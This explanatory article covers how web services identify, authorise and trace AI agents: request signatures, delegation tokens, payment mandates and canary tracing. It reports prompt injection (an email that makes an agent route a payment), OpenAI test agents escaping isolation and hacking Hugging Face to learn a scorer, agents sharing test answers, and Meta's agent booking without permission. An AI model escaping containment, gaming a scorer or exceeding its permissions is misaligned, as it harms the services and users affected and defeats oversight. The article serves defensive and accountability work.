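A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that URL signed the listed parts of the request. It doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request, and the draft states all three limits.

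Anyone can register a domain that sounds like a travel agency and publish keys on it. GreyNoise's scanners could have validly signed every request under a domain of their own. The main improvement on the user-agent string is that they could not have signed as Anthropic or OpenAI. The airline can also tell that today's caller controls the same URL as yesterday's, so it can build a record of how that caller behaves, but a caller with a bad record can move to a new URL. Meunier and Major acknowledge this and say the protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

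The draft's scope excludes authenticating human users and delegating authority, so the airline would need separate proof that Ruth authorized the booking.

All the agency's customers share the URL, so the airline still couldn't block only Ruth's hotel session. Meunier and Major recommend separate keys and directories for agents that a developer wants to distinguish, but advise against tying a key to one person, because services could use it to track that person.

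The agency could also use the signature to identify the session, because an agent may sign extra headers. It could put the session's identifier, 7f41c9, in a header and include that header in the signature. The airline could then report that session to the agency, and nobody without the agency's private key could attach the identifier to a different request. The draft defines no header for this, so the agency and the airline would have to agree on one.

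If the agency's assistant works through a browser hosted by another company, both companies can sign the same request. The browser company's signature can also cover the agency's signature, recording that the browser company passed on a request the agency had signed. The signatures still don't show that the agency authorised the browser company to act for it.

### Unsigned and unverifiable requests

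Most web requests carry no signature. Meunier and Major write that a service learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature, because the sender could be a person or a program and need not be evading anything. The airline may still refuse unsigned requests, as Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024, or ask for a signature. But either would be the airline's own policy, and the draft gives it no grounds for treating a missing signature as suspicious.

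Failed checks need similar care. Meunier and Major distinguish an invalid signature from one that is unverified, for example because the agency's directory was offline. Forrester used a similar three-way division for IP addresses. On his site, 20 requests claimed to come from CCBot, the crawler of the web archive Common Crawl. His script marked four as forged and the other 16 as unverifiable, because their addresses had no entry in the public records he was checking. The missing entries alone didn't show that those requests were forged, but after looking up who owned the addresses, he concluded that all 20 were impostors.

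### Replay and stolen keys

A replay is a signed request that somebody has copied and sent again. Encryption hides requests from outsiders in transit, but companies that handle the airline's traffic can read them, and copies may end up in logs.

The damage depends on what the signature covers. The draft requires it to cover only the destination site and the Signature-Agent entry. A signature with that minimum works for any page, method or content on the airline's site until it expires. The example above also covers the method and the path, so a thief who copied it couldn't use it to cancel a booking. But the path ends at the question mark, so the thief could change Oslo to Rome without invalidating the signature. Covering the complete address would prevent this, although the signature would then fail if a machine along the way reordered the search terms.

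Booking a seat is riskier than searching for one because the passenger's name travels in the body of the request, which none of the standard signed parts covers. To protect the body, the agent has to add a digest, a short string computed from it, and sign that as well. Meunier and Major leave the digest optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and requiring one would force agents to hold the whole body in memory before sending it. An agent that makes bookings should include a digest, because otherwise someone who copied Ruth's signed booking could put another passenger's name in it.

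A signed request works only at the site it was signed for, because the signature covers that site's domain name. If the airline forwarded Ruth's request to a hotel, the hotel's server would reject it. This prevents much of the instance spoofing that Chan and colleagues worried about.

To stop replays at the same site, the agent can sign a single-use number (a nonce), and the airline can refuse any it has seen before. This requires a record shared across all the airline's servers, and the draft lets each service decide whether that is worthwhile.

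A stolen private key is worse, because the thief can sign new requests. The draft contains no way to revoke a key. The agency can remove the key from the directory, but each service will keep accepting it until the service next refreshes its copy. In the draft's sample directory, copies are set to expire after one day. The agency has no channel for warning services sooner. The airline could block the agency's URL in the meantime, but that would shut out all the agency's customers.

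Meunier and Major forbid a service from dropping its stored keys when it can't reach the directory, because a brief fault at the agency would then invalidate the agency's keys everywhere at once. The drawback is that a service cut off from the directory won't learn that the agency has removed a stolen key.

### A card with contact details

A URL tells the airline little about the agent behind it, and a separate proposal would add a description. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, define a "Signature Agent Card", a small file that the signer publishes about itself. For Ruth's assistant it could contain:

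```
{
  "client_id": "https://travel-agency.example/assistant",
  "client_name": "Travel Assistant",
  "client_uri": "https://travel-agency.example/about-assistant",
  "contacts": ["mailto:abuse@travel-agency.example"],
  "jwks_uri": "https://travel-agency.example/.well-known/
               http-message-signatures-directory",
  "web_bot_auth": {
    "trigger": "fetcher",
    "rate-expectation": "avg=1rps;max=5rps"
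  }
}
```

The "client_id" is the card's own address, "client_uri" leads to a page explaining what the assistant does with the data it collects, and "jwks_uri" gives the location of the keys. "Fetcher" means that a user starts each request, while the alternative, "crawler", is for programs that scan sites on their own. From the last line, the airline can expect about one request a second and at most five. Other fields can give the agent's purpose for collecting data, the robots.txt instructions it obeys, and its IP addresses.

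The card's format extends the one that OAuth clients already use to describe themselves, which authorization servers also fetch for MCP clients. An agency that has published a description for MCP could therefore use it as its card. The request can link to the card directly, or the airline can find it through a registry, which is a list of card addresses that anyone may publish.

The card supplies the contact details that were missing from the three attributes Chan and colleagues suggested for a first trial, but it has no field for the underlying model, test results or past incidents. Almost every field is optional, and the signer supplies whatever information the card contains. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that people may add entries to a registry for properties that are not their own. They suggest that the reader check any signatures, but, as with other agent cards, this does not confirm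 the contents.

This proposal is also at an earlier stage than the signing protocol. The June 2026 text is an individual draft that expires on 28 December. It marks the format for rate limits and most of the privacy section as still to do.

### Who signs and who checks

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the browser that ChatGPT Work runs in the cloud signs its requests and gives chatgpt.com as its Signature-Agent. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which deliver or protect websites for other companies, verify these signatures automatically. All four identify the browser by their existing entries for ChatGPT Agent, so a site that relies on those entries can't tell the two products apart. OpenAI's page still shows the Signature-Agent header in an older form, a plain string without a label, which the September draft permits services to accept. At launch this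 browser could not sign in to websites or make payments, so it could have found Ruth a fare but not booked it.

Google is more tentative. According to its *Changelog*, it added the Google-Agent user-agent string to its documentation on 20 March 2026 and instructions for Web Bot Auth on 4 May. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that only some Google-Agent requests are signed, under the name agent.bot.goog, and advises sites to keep checking addresses and user-agent strings. It also suggests that a site that needs to respond quickly can answer first, check the signature afterwards, and apply any penalty to the caller's later requests. That would be sensible for a fare search but not for a payment, which would go through before the check.

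A Cloudflare engineer co-wrote the draft, and Cloudflare's network checks signatures for its customers. Its *Web Bot Auth* documentation tells bot operators how to create a key and use the protocol with Cloudflare's services. Cloudflare's directory separates "verified bots" from "signed agents". Its *The age of agents* defines a signed agent as one that end users generally direct and whose requests the hosting platform signs. The signature may therefore identify only the platform. If the travel agency rented its browsers from another company, the airline's log might show that company's URL instead of the agency's. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* names OpenAI as the operator but lists access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control the agent.

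Browserbase, which rents out browsers for agents, is one such platform. Its *Showing up on the web with agent identity* presents "Verified" browsers that use Web Bot Auth, and the company says it used to describe the underlying work as "stealth". Customers have to ask its staff for access. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* also lists Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Browser as signing by default, but its evidence is another company's website, not Amazon's documentation.

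A service can check signatures itself, as the ticket seller SeatGeek did by writing its own code to verify those from ChatGPT Agent. Its engineers listed mistakes that can make a genuine signature fail, such as including the search terms in the path or assuming that the signed parts always come in the same order. They found such errors by comparing their results with those of Cloudflare's published code.

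Signing was still rare at the start of 2026. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, while six agents used user-agent strings like Chrome's and home or local IP addresses. Signing didn't guarantee access. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent got stuck at Turnstile, Cloudflare's replacement for the puzzles that ask visitors to prove they are human. The researchers think its unusual headers were probably the cause. Two agents that didn't sign their requests, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence in the study when running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model.

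## Showing who authorised the agent

A signed request can show an airline which company's software is calling, but it can't show whether a customer asked for what the software is doing. Biometric Update's *Indicio* reports a hypothetical example that Michael Zureik, an adviser to the digital-credentials company Indicio, gave at a webinar on 20 November 2026. A traveller called Sarah gives her household AI assistant her frequent-flyer login so that it can watch fares and send her updates. One night the assistant redeems 120,000 of her miles without her permission.

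The airline can confirm only that somebody using Sarah's login redeemed the miles. Her husband, Tom, may have asked the assistant for a flight, an intruder may have taken over the assistant, or the assistant may have made a mistake. Sarah may also have booked the flight herself and regretted it. The airline should lock the account if there was an intruder and keep the booking if Sarah made it, but its records look the same in both cases.

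### Why a borrowed login hides the agent

A website treats anyone who enters the right password as the account holder. Sarah only wanted the assistant to watch fares, but lending it her password let it do everything she can do on the account. The airline's records attribute everything to the customer, as with Ruth's login. The same confusion arises when an agent reuses its user's access token instead of getting its own. *AI Identity* concludes that reusing tokens this way and using broad API keys both destroy the accountability that made OAuth valuable. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey that Indicio cited, 68 percent of IT and security professionals could not tell an AI's actions from a person's.

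Hiding the password from the agent protects the password but doesn't show the outside service that an agent is logging in. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* describes a version of the password manager 1Password for Anthropic's Claude. When Claude reaches a login page, 1Password shows the user which login Claude is requesting and why. After the user approves with a biometric check, 1Password fills in the password without showing it to the model. An attacker who manipulates Claude therefore can't make it reveal the password, but the airline still sees an ordinary login by Sarah.

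If the assistant had its own API key, the airline could distinguish its actions from Sarah's, but could not tell from the key whether Sarah or Tom gave the instruction, or whether anybody did. According to Biometric Update, Delta lets agents book through customers' accounts and holds the customers responsible, so it can assign a loss without establishing what happened.

### A token that identifies both the user and the agent

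South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extended OAuth to record who delegated what to which agent. They build on OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that lets people sign in to one site with an account from another. Their design uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the kind that websites already use for everyday logins, and it identifies Sarah.
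- The agent-ID token identifies the assistant. It can also contain the sort of information that Chan and colleagues proposed for agent IDs, such as the system's limitations.
- The delegation token states what Sarah allows the assistant to do. She signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens, for example by including a hash of each. (Any change to a piece of data also changes its hash.)

For Sarah, the process would go as follows:

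1. She signs in to an OpenID provider, the company that confirms her identity to other sites.
2. She registers the assistant with that provider. The assistant's supplier could do this for her automatically when it sets the assistant up.
3. She signs a delegation token that lets the assistant look up fares and her miles balance until the end of the month.
4. The assistant presents the tokens to the airline.
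5. The airline checks that both identity tokens are genuine, that the delegation token refers to them, and that Sarah signed it. It also checks that the delegation is still valid and covers the request.

When the assistant tries to redeem miles, the last check fails and the airline refuses. South and colleagues point out that users can already set limits in an agent's prompt, but that prompts can fail. A limit that the airline can read doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

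Existing OAuth standards offer a simpler way to identify both parties. In a procedure called token exchange, an authorization server swaps one token for another and can add an "act" field, short for actor. The result might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.airline.example",
  "aud": "https://tools.airline.example",
  "sub": "sarah-4471",
  "act": { "sub": "household-assistant" },
  "scope": "fares:read miles:read",
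  "exp": 1796137320
}
```

The "iss" field gives the issuer, and "aud" gives the service that may accept the token. The outer "sub" identifies Sarah, and the "sub" inside "act" identifies the assistant. The last two lines limit the token to reading fares and miles until 15:02 UTC on 1 December 2026. The issuer signs the whole token, so the assistant can't add a scope or extend the time limit. If something goes wrong, the airline can see from its log that the assistant made the call on Sarah's behalf.

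Sarah also needs to know which agent she is approving. Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed identifying the agent in the consent request and requiring it to authenticate itself before collecting the token. Their draft expired in February 2026.

The current Model Context Protocol rules don't cover how the authorization server works internally, so whoever runs that server decides whether its tokens identify the agent. They are more specific about how a client asks for permission. When the airline's tool server refuses the first call, it should list the scopes the call needs, and the client should request those. If the server lists none, the client requests every scope the airline publishes as supported. The protocol's maintainers intend that published list to include only the scopes needed for basic use. If an airline also included redemptions, Sarah's assistant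 would ask for permission to spend her miles just to look up a fare.

If Sarah's token covers only reading and the assistant tries to redeem miles, the client can ask her to approve a new token that combines the old scopes with the missing one. In the air-miles case, she would have seen a request that night instead of finding out afterwards. But if she approved it, the new token could cover any redemption, not just the one she intended. The client may also hold a refresh token, which lets it get new access tokens without asking her again. Long tasks need something like this because an agent may still be working long after the user's first interaction with it, as Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*.

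Even a narrow token identifies the person who consented, not the person who gave the instruction. If Sarah had allowed redemptions and Tom had asked for the flight, the airline would have received the same token as if Sarah had asked. Either the assistant would have to tell Sarah and Tom apart, or the airline would have to ask Sarah to approve each redemption.

### When the agent passes work to a second agent

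Suppose Ruth's travel assistant books the flight itself but gives the hotel search to a specialist agent run by another company. The hotel then receives a call from an agent Ruth has never heard of.

Ruth's identity can disappear at this point. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how the first agent summarises the task, the second receives only part of it, and the final call uses a credential that identifies the calling software but not the user. Forwarding Ruth's token would be a poor solution, because any company that received it could use it to act for her, and the Model Context Protocol rules would require the hotel's server to reject it. The next service therefore needs a new token, and somebody has to make sure it identifies Ruth.

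Token exchange can do this by nesting one "act" field inside another. The hotel's token would identify Ruth as the user, the specialist as the current caller, and the travel assistant as the agent before it. Liu, Krishnan and Parecki (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, identify two gaps in this record. It lists the agents but not the limits that applied at each step, so if Ruth approved one room for up to €150, the hotel couldn't learn that from the list. The authorization server also writes the record without any cryptographic confirmation from the agent that delegated the work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds that recording a chain of delegation doesn't reduce anyone's authority, and that authority should narrow at each step.

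The chain is harder to keep between companies. The travel agency and the hotel specialist, for example, may not share an authorization server. An IETF draft, Transaction Tokens for Agents, preserves the original user's identity as a request moves between services. But according to *AIP* (2026), which proposes an alternative, the draft works only within one trust domain and gives each service the same authority as the one before it.

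Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested what survives such a chain. They built a mock insurance claim in which a client program started the request and agents for the patient, the hospital and the insurer handled it in turn. Each sender signed its own request. A separate record stated what the patient's side had authorised, including the treatment, the maximum amount and the payee. An authentication code protected this record, and every component that wrote or checked the record used the same secret key to compute the code.

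The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including impersonation, replayed requests and altered amounts. In the attack that succeeded, the patient's agent had passed a set of permissions to the hospital's agent, and the researchers added permission to approve the reimbursement. The software checked that the right agents appeared in the right order, but it didn't compare each agent's permissions with the next agent's. The researchers ran this test on the path check alone, so the result doesn't show that an outsider without the key could defeat the whole system.

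In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent was dishonest. It raised the limit from €120 to €9,000, recomputed the code with the shared key and signed its request as usual. The insurer's agent accepted everything. With a shared key, anyone who can check a code can also create one, so the code showed only that some holder of the key had written the record. If the patient's agent had signed the limit with its own private key, the hospital's agent could have read the limit but not replaced it. Security checks in the full system took about 5 milliseconds, not counting network time, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

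Macaroons, an older kind of credential, let each holder add restrictions but not remove them. Before handing one to the hotel specialist, the travel assistant could add "one room", "at most €150" and "until 18:00". It would compute a new authentication code from the old code and the added text, and pass on only the new code. Nobody can recover the old code from the new one, so the specialist couldn't remove these restrictions. This works only if the hotel's software understands every restriction.

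South and colleagues suggest a procedure for agents that communicate in ordinary language. In their example, a project-management agent, Alice, asks an accounting agent, Bob, for financial data and describes the user's limits. Bob restates those limits precisely, for example as read-only access to two columns of a named dataset, and the user or Alice approves them. This leaves a record to check later. But if Alice approves the limits, no person has confirmed that either agent understood the user. Bob's side also still has to enforce them.

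### Signed credentials and mandates

A verifiable credential is a digitally signed statement that a person keeps and can show to different services. For example, a passport office could sign a statement about Sarah, which she would store in a wallet app on her phone. Any airline that trusted the passport office could check the signature, even if Sarah had no account with that airline. In the payment protocol described below, a mandate is a signed record of what a user has approved.

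The identity company Proof has published x401, an open protocol with which a website can ask an agent for such credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Proof's x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization*. If Sarah's airline used it, a redemption would go as follows:

1. The assistant asks the airline's website to redeem miles.
2. The website replies with a request for proof. The request specifies which credentials the airline accepts and includes a nonce, and the airline should sign it.
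3. The assistant passes the request, unaltered, to Sarah's wallet.
4. If Sarah approves, the wallet returns a signed answer made for that website and that nonce.
5. The assistant repeats its original call with the answer attached.
6. The website checks the issuer, the signatures, the nonce, and whether the credential has expired or its issuer has revoked it.

The assistant relays the answer but can't create one itself. After a successful check, the website can give the assistant a short-lived token so that Sarah doesn't have to approve every step. In the example in Proof's *x401* specification (draft 0.2.0), the token lasts five minutes.

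By itself, this answer shows that someone who could use Sarah's credential responded to the airline's request. The specification makes it optional to tie the answer to a particular agent, and treats evidence that the user delegated authority to that agent as an extra. Proof's *Introducing x401* says that a credential may come with signed proof that the user authorised the agent to use it. An airline that asked only for proof of identity would therefore learn who Sarah is, but not whether she agreed to spend 120,000 miles. To confirm that, it would also have to ask her to sign the transaction.

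Proof also offers transaction signing. The company said in an announcement carried by PYMNTS in autumn 2026 that a person can approve a purchase or bank transfer in its wallet, and that the signature becomes invalid if the agent changes the amount or recipient.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* shows in more detail why a change has this effect. Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, which is using it as a starting point for rules on purchases by agents. Suppose Ruth's assistant has found a ticket to Oslo for €380:

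1. The airline writes out the checkout, meaning the ticket, the price and the other terms, and signs it.
2. The assistant prepares a checkout mandate containing a hash of that document.
3. A "trusted surface" shows Ruth the purchase, and she signs the mandate. This is a screen run by ordinary software, with no language model involved.
4. The assistant sends the mandate to the airline, which computes the hash of its own checkout again and compares the two.

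If someone changes €380 to €580 in the checkout, its hash will no longer match the one Ruth signed. Putting the new hash into the mandate would invalidate her signature, and the attacker would need her private key to sign again. A separate payment mandate with the same hash goes to the companies that handle the money, so nobody can use Ruth's approval to pay for something else.

Ruth may not be available when the right fare appears, so AP2 lets her sign an "open" mandate, which sets constraints instead of approving a finished purchase. She might allow one return ticket to Oslo for up to €400, bought before midnight. The open mandate includes the assistant's public key, so an agent without the matching private key can't use it. When the assistant finds a ticket, it signs the purchase with its own key and sends both documents to the airline, which checks the ticket against each constraint.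 The airline would reject a ticket at €401, but it would accept one at €399 with an overnight layover unless Ruth had ruled that out.

AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, but one safeguard depends on the agent following a rule. It must not present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, because otherwise it could buy several tickets with one approval. An airline sees only its own sales, so a company that sees both payments would probably have to catch a second purchase made elsewhere. The current version also doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it doesn't help the hotel specialist.

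Trevor Butterworth of Indicio argues that AP2 and Mastercard's similar Verifiable Intent establish what a user authorised but don't independently establish who the user is. Indicio sells identity credentials that would do this. His argument is still consistent with the AP2 specification, which lets a recipient rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of a credential held by the user.

### What a grant of authority should record

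Showing who authorised an agent is harder for government services, because people often act for a child, a parent or a company. At a webinar on 11 November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, assessed how well existing systems handle such cases. She said that every grant of authority should record the items in the table, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. In the example, Ruth has power of attorney for her father and uses an agent to apply for his pension.

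| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Principal | Ruth's father |
| Grantor | Ruth, under the power of attorney |
| Actor | The agent, under its own ID |
| Permitted acts and their limits | Submit one pension application, without changing his bank details |
| Individual or joint action | Ruth can approve alone, without her brother |
| Validity and status | Until 31 December 2026, not withdrawn |
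| Further delegation | Not allowed |

The record needs to name Ruth as the grantor, because if it listed only the principal and the actor, the pension office could not see that she had approved the application or check her right to do so.

Eichholtzer described three ways for a service to check a grant. The service can hold the record itself, which is simple but means that Ruth has to file the grant with every office. It can query an authoritative outside source, as Finnish services do when they use Suomi.fi e-Authorizations to check whether one person may act for another. A withdrawal can then take effect everywhere at once, but the source has to be online, and its operator can see which services Ruth's agent is using. Or the service can accept portable signed evidence, such as a verifiable credential, which it can check offline, though it may then miss a recent withdrawal.

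Eichholtzer rated existing infrastructure "strong" at using a national ID system to authenticate the person who approves an action, and "partial" at establishing on whose behalf the agent acts. She rated it "weak" at proving that someone may represent a company, because the proof often relies only on administrative records. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind an international system of company identifiers, has proposed an Agent Mandate Credential that an agent could use to prove its authority and its link to an organisation.

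A way to confirm that a specific action falls within the agent's authority is still "to be built". AP2's constraints do this for purchases, where software can compare a price with a limit. It is much less clear how software would decide whether a letter to the pension office falls within the instruction "help my father with his application".

### When the authority is valid but the action is wrong

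Asking the user more often is the obvious protection against overreach, but it becomes less effective as requests multiply. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people grant requests without reading them. Their own design could add to it, because Ruth might have to sign in separately for every service her assistant uses. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that people who face too many requests start giving blanket approvals, while too few requests leave old permissions in force after the task has changed. It suggests narrow tokens for low-risk reading, checks by the service for medium risks, and fresh approval from the user for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Under this rule, Sarah's assistant could look up fares while she slept but would need her approval before spending miles. Eichholtzer also recommends plain consent screens, since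 an attacker may try to get the person to approve something they don't understand.

Broad scopes cause problems even when the user has read the request carefully. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, an OAuth scope such as "files.read" doesn't specify which task the files are for, who may receive their contents, or that access ends when the task does. *Bounded Agents* notes that a token allowing an agent to read documents and send email also allows it to email a confidential document to a stranger. Each action is within scope, and the harm comes only from combining them. A newer OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a client ask for permission for a particular transaction, but somebody still has to turn what the user wants into precise terms.

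South and colleagues propose that a language model write those terms and the user check them. In their example, the user allows an agent to work in the folders for "projectAlpha" but not in those with financial information, and the model turns this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders. The model may misread the instruction, the user may miss the mistake, or an attacker's text may influence what the model writes. They would therefore restrict what the agent can reach, such as files and accounts, and treat descriptions of the task only as guidance.

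An agent can also exceed its instructions when no attacker is involved. Meta employees testing the company's Muse agent reported that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission, according to internal chats that Reuters obtained. Meta called such cases "isolated incidents".

Manipulation is harder to handle, because the credentials are genuine and belong to the right agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains planted text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that it only had permission to read. The finance agent has a valid payment credential, so the payment service makes the transfer. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf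 of someone who has none.

A credential that kept the read-only limit through the handover would have stopped the transfer. A rule requiring the user's signature on each payment would also have stopped it, if the user had noticed the unfamiliar recipient before signing. Neither measure would stop an agent from misusing a permission it had, for example by leaving an invoice out of the summary because of instructions in an email.

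*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that software outside the model check each call before it runs. The cloud providers' existing controls can limit which tools an agent uses, but they can't determine whether a particular call serves the user's task. In the invoice example, the check would have to establish that the request to pay came from an email rather than the user. The payment service can't do this check because it receives only the finance agent's call.

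## Tracing an unidentified agent through its model provider

Identifiers, signatures and delegation tokens help a service only if someone has attached them to the agent's calls. In July 2026, agents with no such credentials broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system of autonomous AI agents carried out the whole attack, spreading through several internal systems over a weekend and leaving a record of more than 17,000 events. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know which model the agents were using. It might have been a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or one that anyone can download and run.

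The agents were OpenAI's. The company had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to the evaluation group METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The main purpose of the attack seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

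OpenAI's technical report on the incident, over which California has since sued the company, describes how OpenAI and Hugging Face learned that their investigations were connected. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to odd activity in their research systems, which they had no reason to connect with the break-in. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. It also told OpenAI that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

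The server name was a clue linking the two companies, but they discovered the connection by coincidence a week after the attack ended, when one company asked for help with credentials that the other recognised.

### Two records that don't refer to each other

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, use the incident to illustrate what they call the attribution gap. The service that an agent harms has a record of what the agent did. The model provider has a record of the model's input and output text and the account that made each call. Nothing in either record lets someone find the matching entry in the other.

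The evidence a service normally relies on can also point to the wrong party. OpenAI's agents used credentials belonging to Hugging Face's own users. They also ran the whole campaign from a machine they had taken over at a third company, according to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). An investigator who followed either the accounts or the network traffic would first have reached another victim.

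Investigators can still trace an agent to its source by combining platform records, server logs, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept that this is adequate for a single incident, but object that every case needs its own investigation across several organisations, while agents can cause incidents much faster than people can investigate them.

Outsiders have tracked some agents by the traces they left on public websites. After Reuters reported that thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, had used a wiki to trade answers on a timed test, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the data to his own agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and repeated phrases. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), a group he belongs to has found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites.

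Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* began in a similar way. Three of its authors, who run a startup, learned on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use the startup's product in June. While investigating, they found fragments of code spread across chains of short links that had been public for over two months. One chain contained a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network, and another mentioned an OpenAI server. They decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code, and Hugging Face confirmed that these matched its own findings.

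This kind of investigation can identify the company, at least when the agents are careless, but not the session or account responsible. Watermarking has the same limitation. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output, can at best show which model wrote a text, and thousands of customers may use that model.

### Sending a signal the other way

Since only the provider can connect a session to an account, Chocron and colleagues propose giving the provider something to search for. A canary is a distinctive signal that somebody places in content the agent will read. Suppose an unsigned agent keeps making fake reservations with the airline. The protocol would run as follows:

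1. The airline reports the agent to an authority, meaning an organisation whose requests model providers have agreed to accept. It could be a police force or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authority chooses a canary, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19, and the airline's website includes it in its next reply to the agent.
3. The authority records when the agent received the reply, and allows a margin on either side for delays and for clocks that disagree.
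4. It sends the canary and this time window to every participating model provider, because it doesn't know which one hosts the agent's model.
5. Each provider searches the text that its models received during the window. Its logs link each call to a session and an account.
6. A provider that finds a match can warn the deployer, slow or suspend the account, or give the result to the authority for investigation.

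The deployer doesn't have to cooperate, because the agent's software must send the airline's reply, including the canary, to the provider's model so that the model can decide what to do next. The provider runs the search itself, so the authority doesn't see anyone else's sessions.

If the agent answers messages or phone calls, the authority can easily place a canary by contacting it. Otherwise the authority has to predict where the agent will go. If an agent is working through a company's staff list, for example, the authority could prepare a reply from the next person on it. A file or page can also contain a trigger that records when something reads it. If the authority guesses wrong, the search finds nothing, but nobody is falsely accused.

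Security teams already plant fake credentials and systems to expose intruders. SANS, a security training organisation, relays advice to use them liberally because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. The stolen Hugging Face credentials happened to work much like planted ones, since each company could recognise them in its own records.

### Exact text and meaning

An exact-text canary is a string that the provider finds by searching for the same characters. The code above has six random characters after its prefix. If each can be a letter or a digit, there are about 2.2 billion possible codes, so an unrelated session is very unlikely to contain the same one. Any long passage the agent received can serve the same purpose if it is unique within the time window. A service could therefore use text it happened to send during an attack, even if nobody had planned to trace the agent.

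In Chocron and colleagues' tests, the search found every code they put into a conversation or a server's reply when the deployer was not filtering the agent's input. The main difficulty is that ordinary software can alter the text before it reaches the model. A phone agent may mishear a code, a browsing agent may summarise a page, and a long-running agent may condense old messages. When a language model extracted the contents of web pages first, the eight codes for which they show results still got through more than 60 percent of the time.

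A deployer who wants to escape detection can also remove exact text. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues use meaning-based canaries, which can survive a change of wording. These are properties such as a caller's mood, the subject of a conversation, or the purpose and layout of a web page. The provider detects them with a classifier, a small model that estimates whether each property is present. The classifier's input is either the session's text or the main model's activations, the numbers that model computes while processing the text.

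Anger alone can't identify a caller, because many callers are angry. The authority therefore secretly picks *k* properties at random from a list. A list of 30 with *k* = 5 gives 142,506 possible choices. The authority writes all *k* properties into the content, and the provider reports any session where it detects at least *m* of them. Setting *m* below *k* allows for properties that disappear on the way or that the classifier misses.

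To see the effect of *m*, suppose that each of the five properties occurs by chance in one in five ordinary sessions, independently of the others. About 5.8 percent of ordinary sessions would then have at least three of the properties, 0.7 percent would have at least four, and 0.03 percent would have all five. Real properties aren't independent. For example, an angry caller is more likely to interrupt or repeat a complaint. Chocron and colleagues keep only properties that are neither very rare nor very common, but they still have to measure the rate of false matches.

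### Three tests

They tested the method on conversations, web pages and a hacking agent.

For the first test, a small language model wrote 200,000 twelve-turn conversations about everyday requests for help. Another model rewrote some of the user's turns to contain the chosen properties. About 180,000 unmarked conversations showed how often the search would match by mistake.

For the web test, the researchers inserted canaries into 10,000 real pages from the Common Crawl archive and compared these pages with about 200,000 unmodified ones.

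In the cyber test, an agent had up to 20 turns to find a hidden piece of text on a deliberately vulnerable website. The test had fifteen such challenges, and each attempt at a challenge counted as one session. The researchers measured false matches on 150 unmarked sessions.

The table gives the results for *k* = 5. The "evader" is a deployer who tries to escape detection by altering what the agent reads.

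| Setting | *m* | Found, no evasion | Found, evader doesn't know the list of properties | Found, evader knows the list | Unmarked items matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Cyber sessions | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The method finds nearly everything when nobody tries to evade it, but its false matches are a serious weakness, especially on the web. Requiring all five properties on web pages reduces false matches from 10.6 to 2.0 percent, but it also lowers the share of marked pages found to 86.3 percent.

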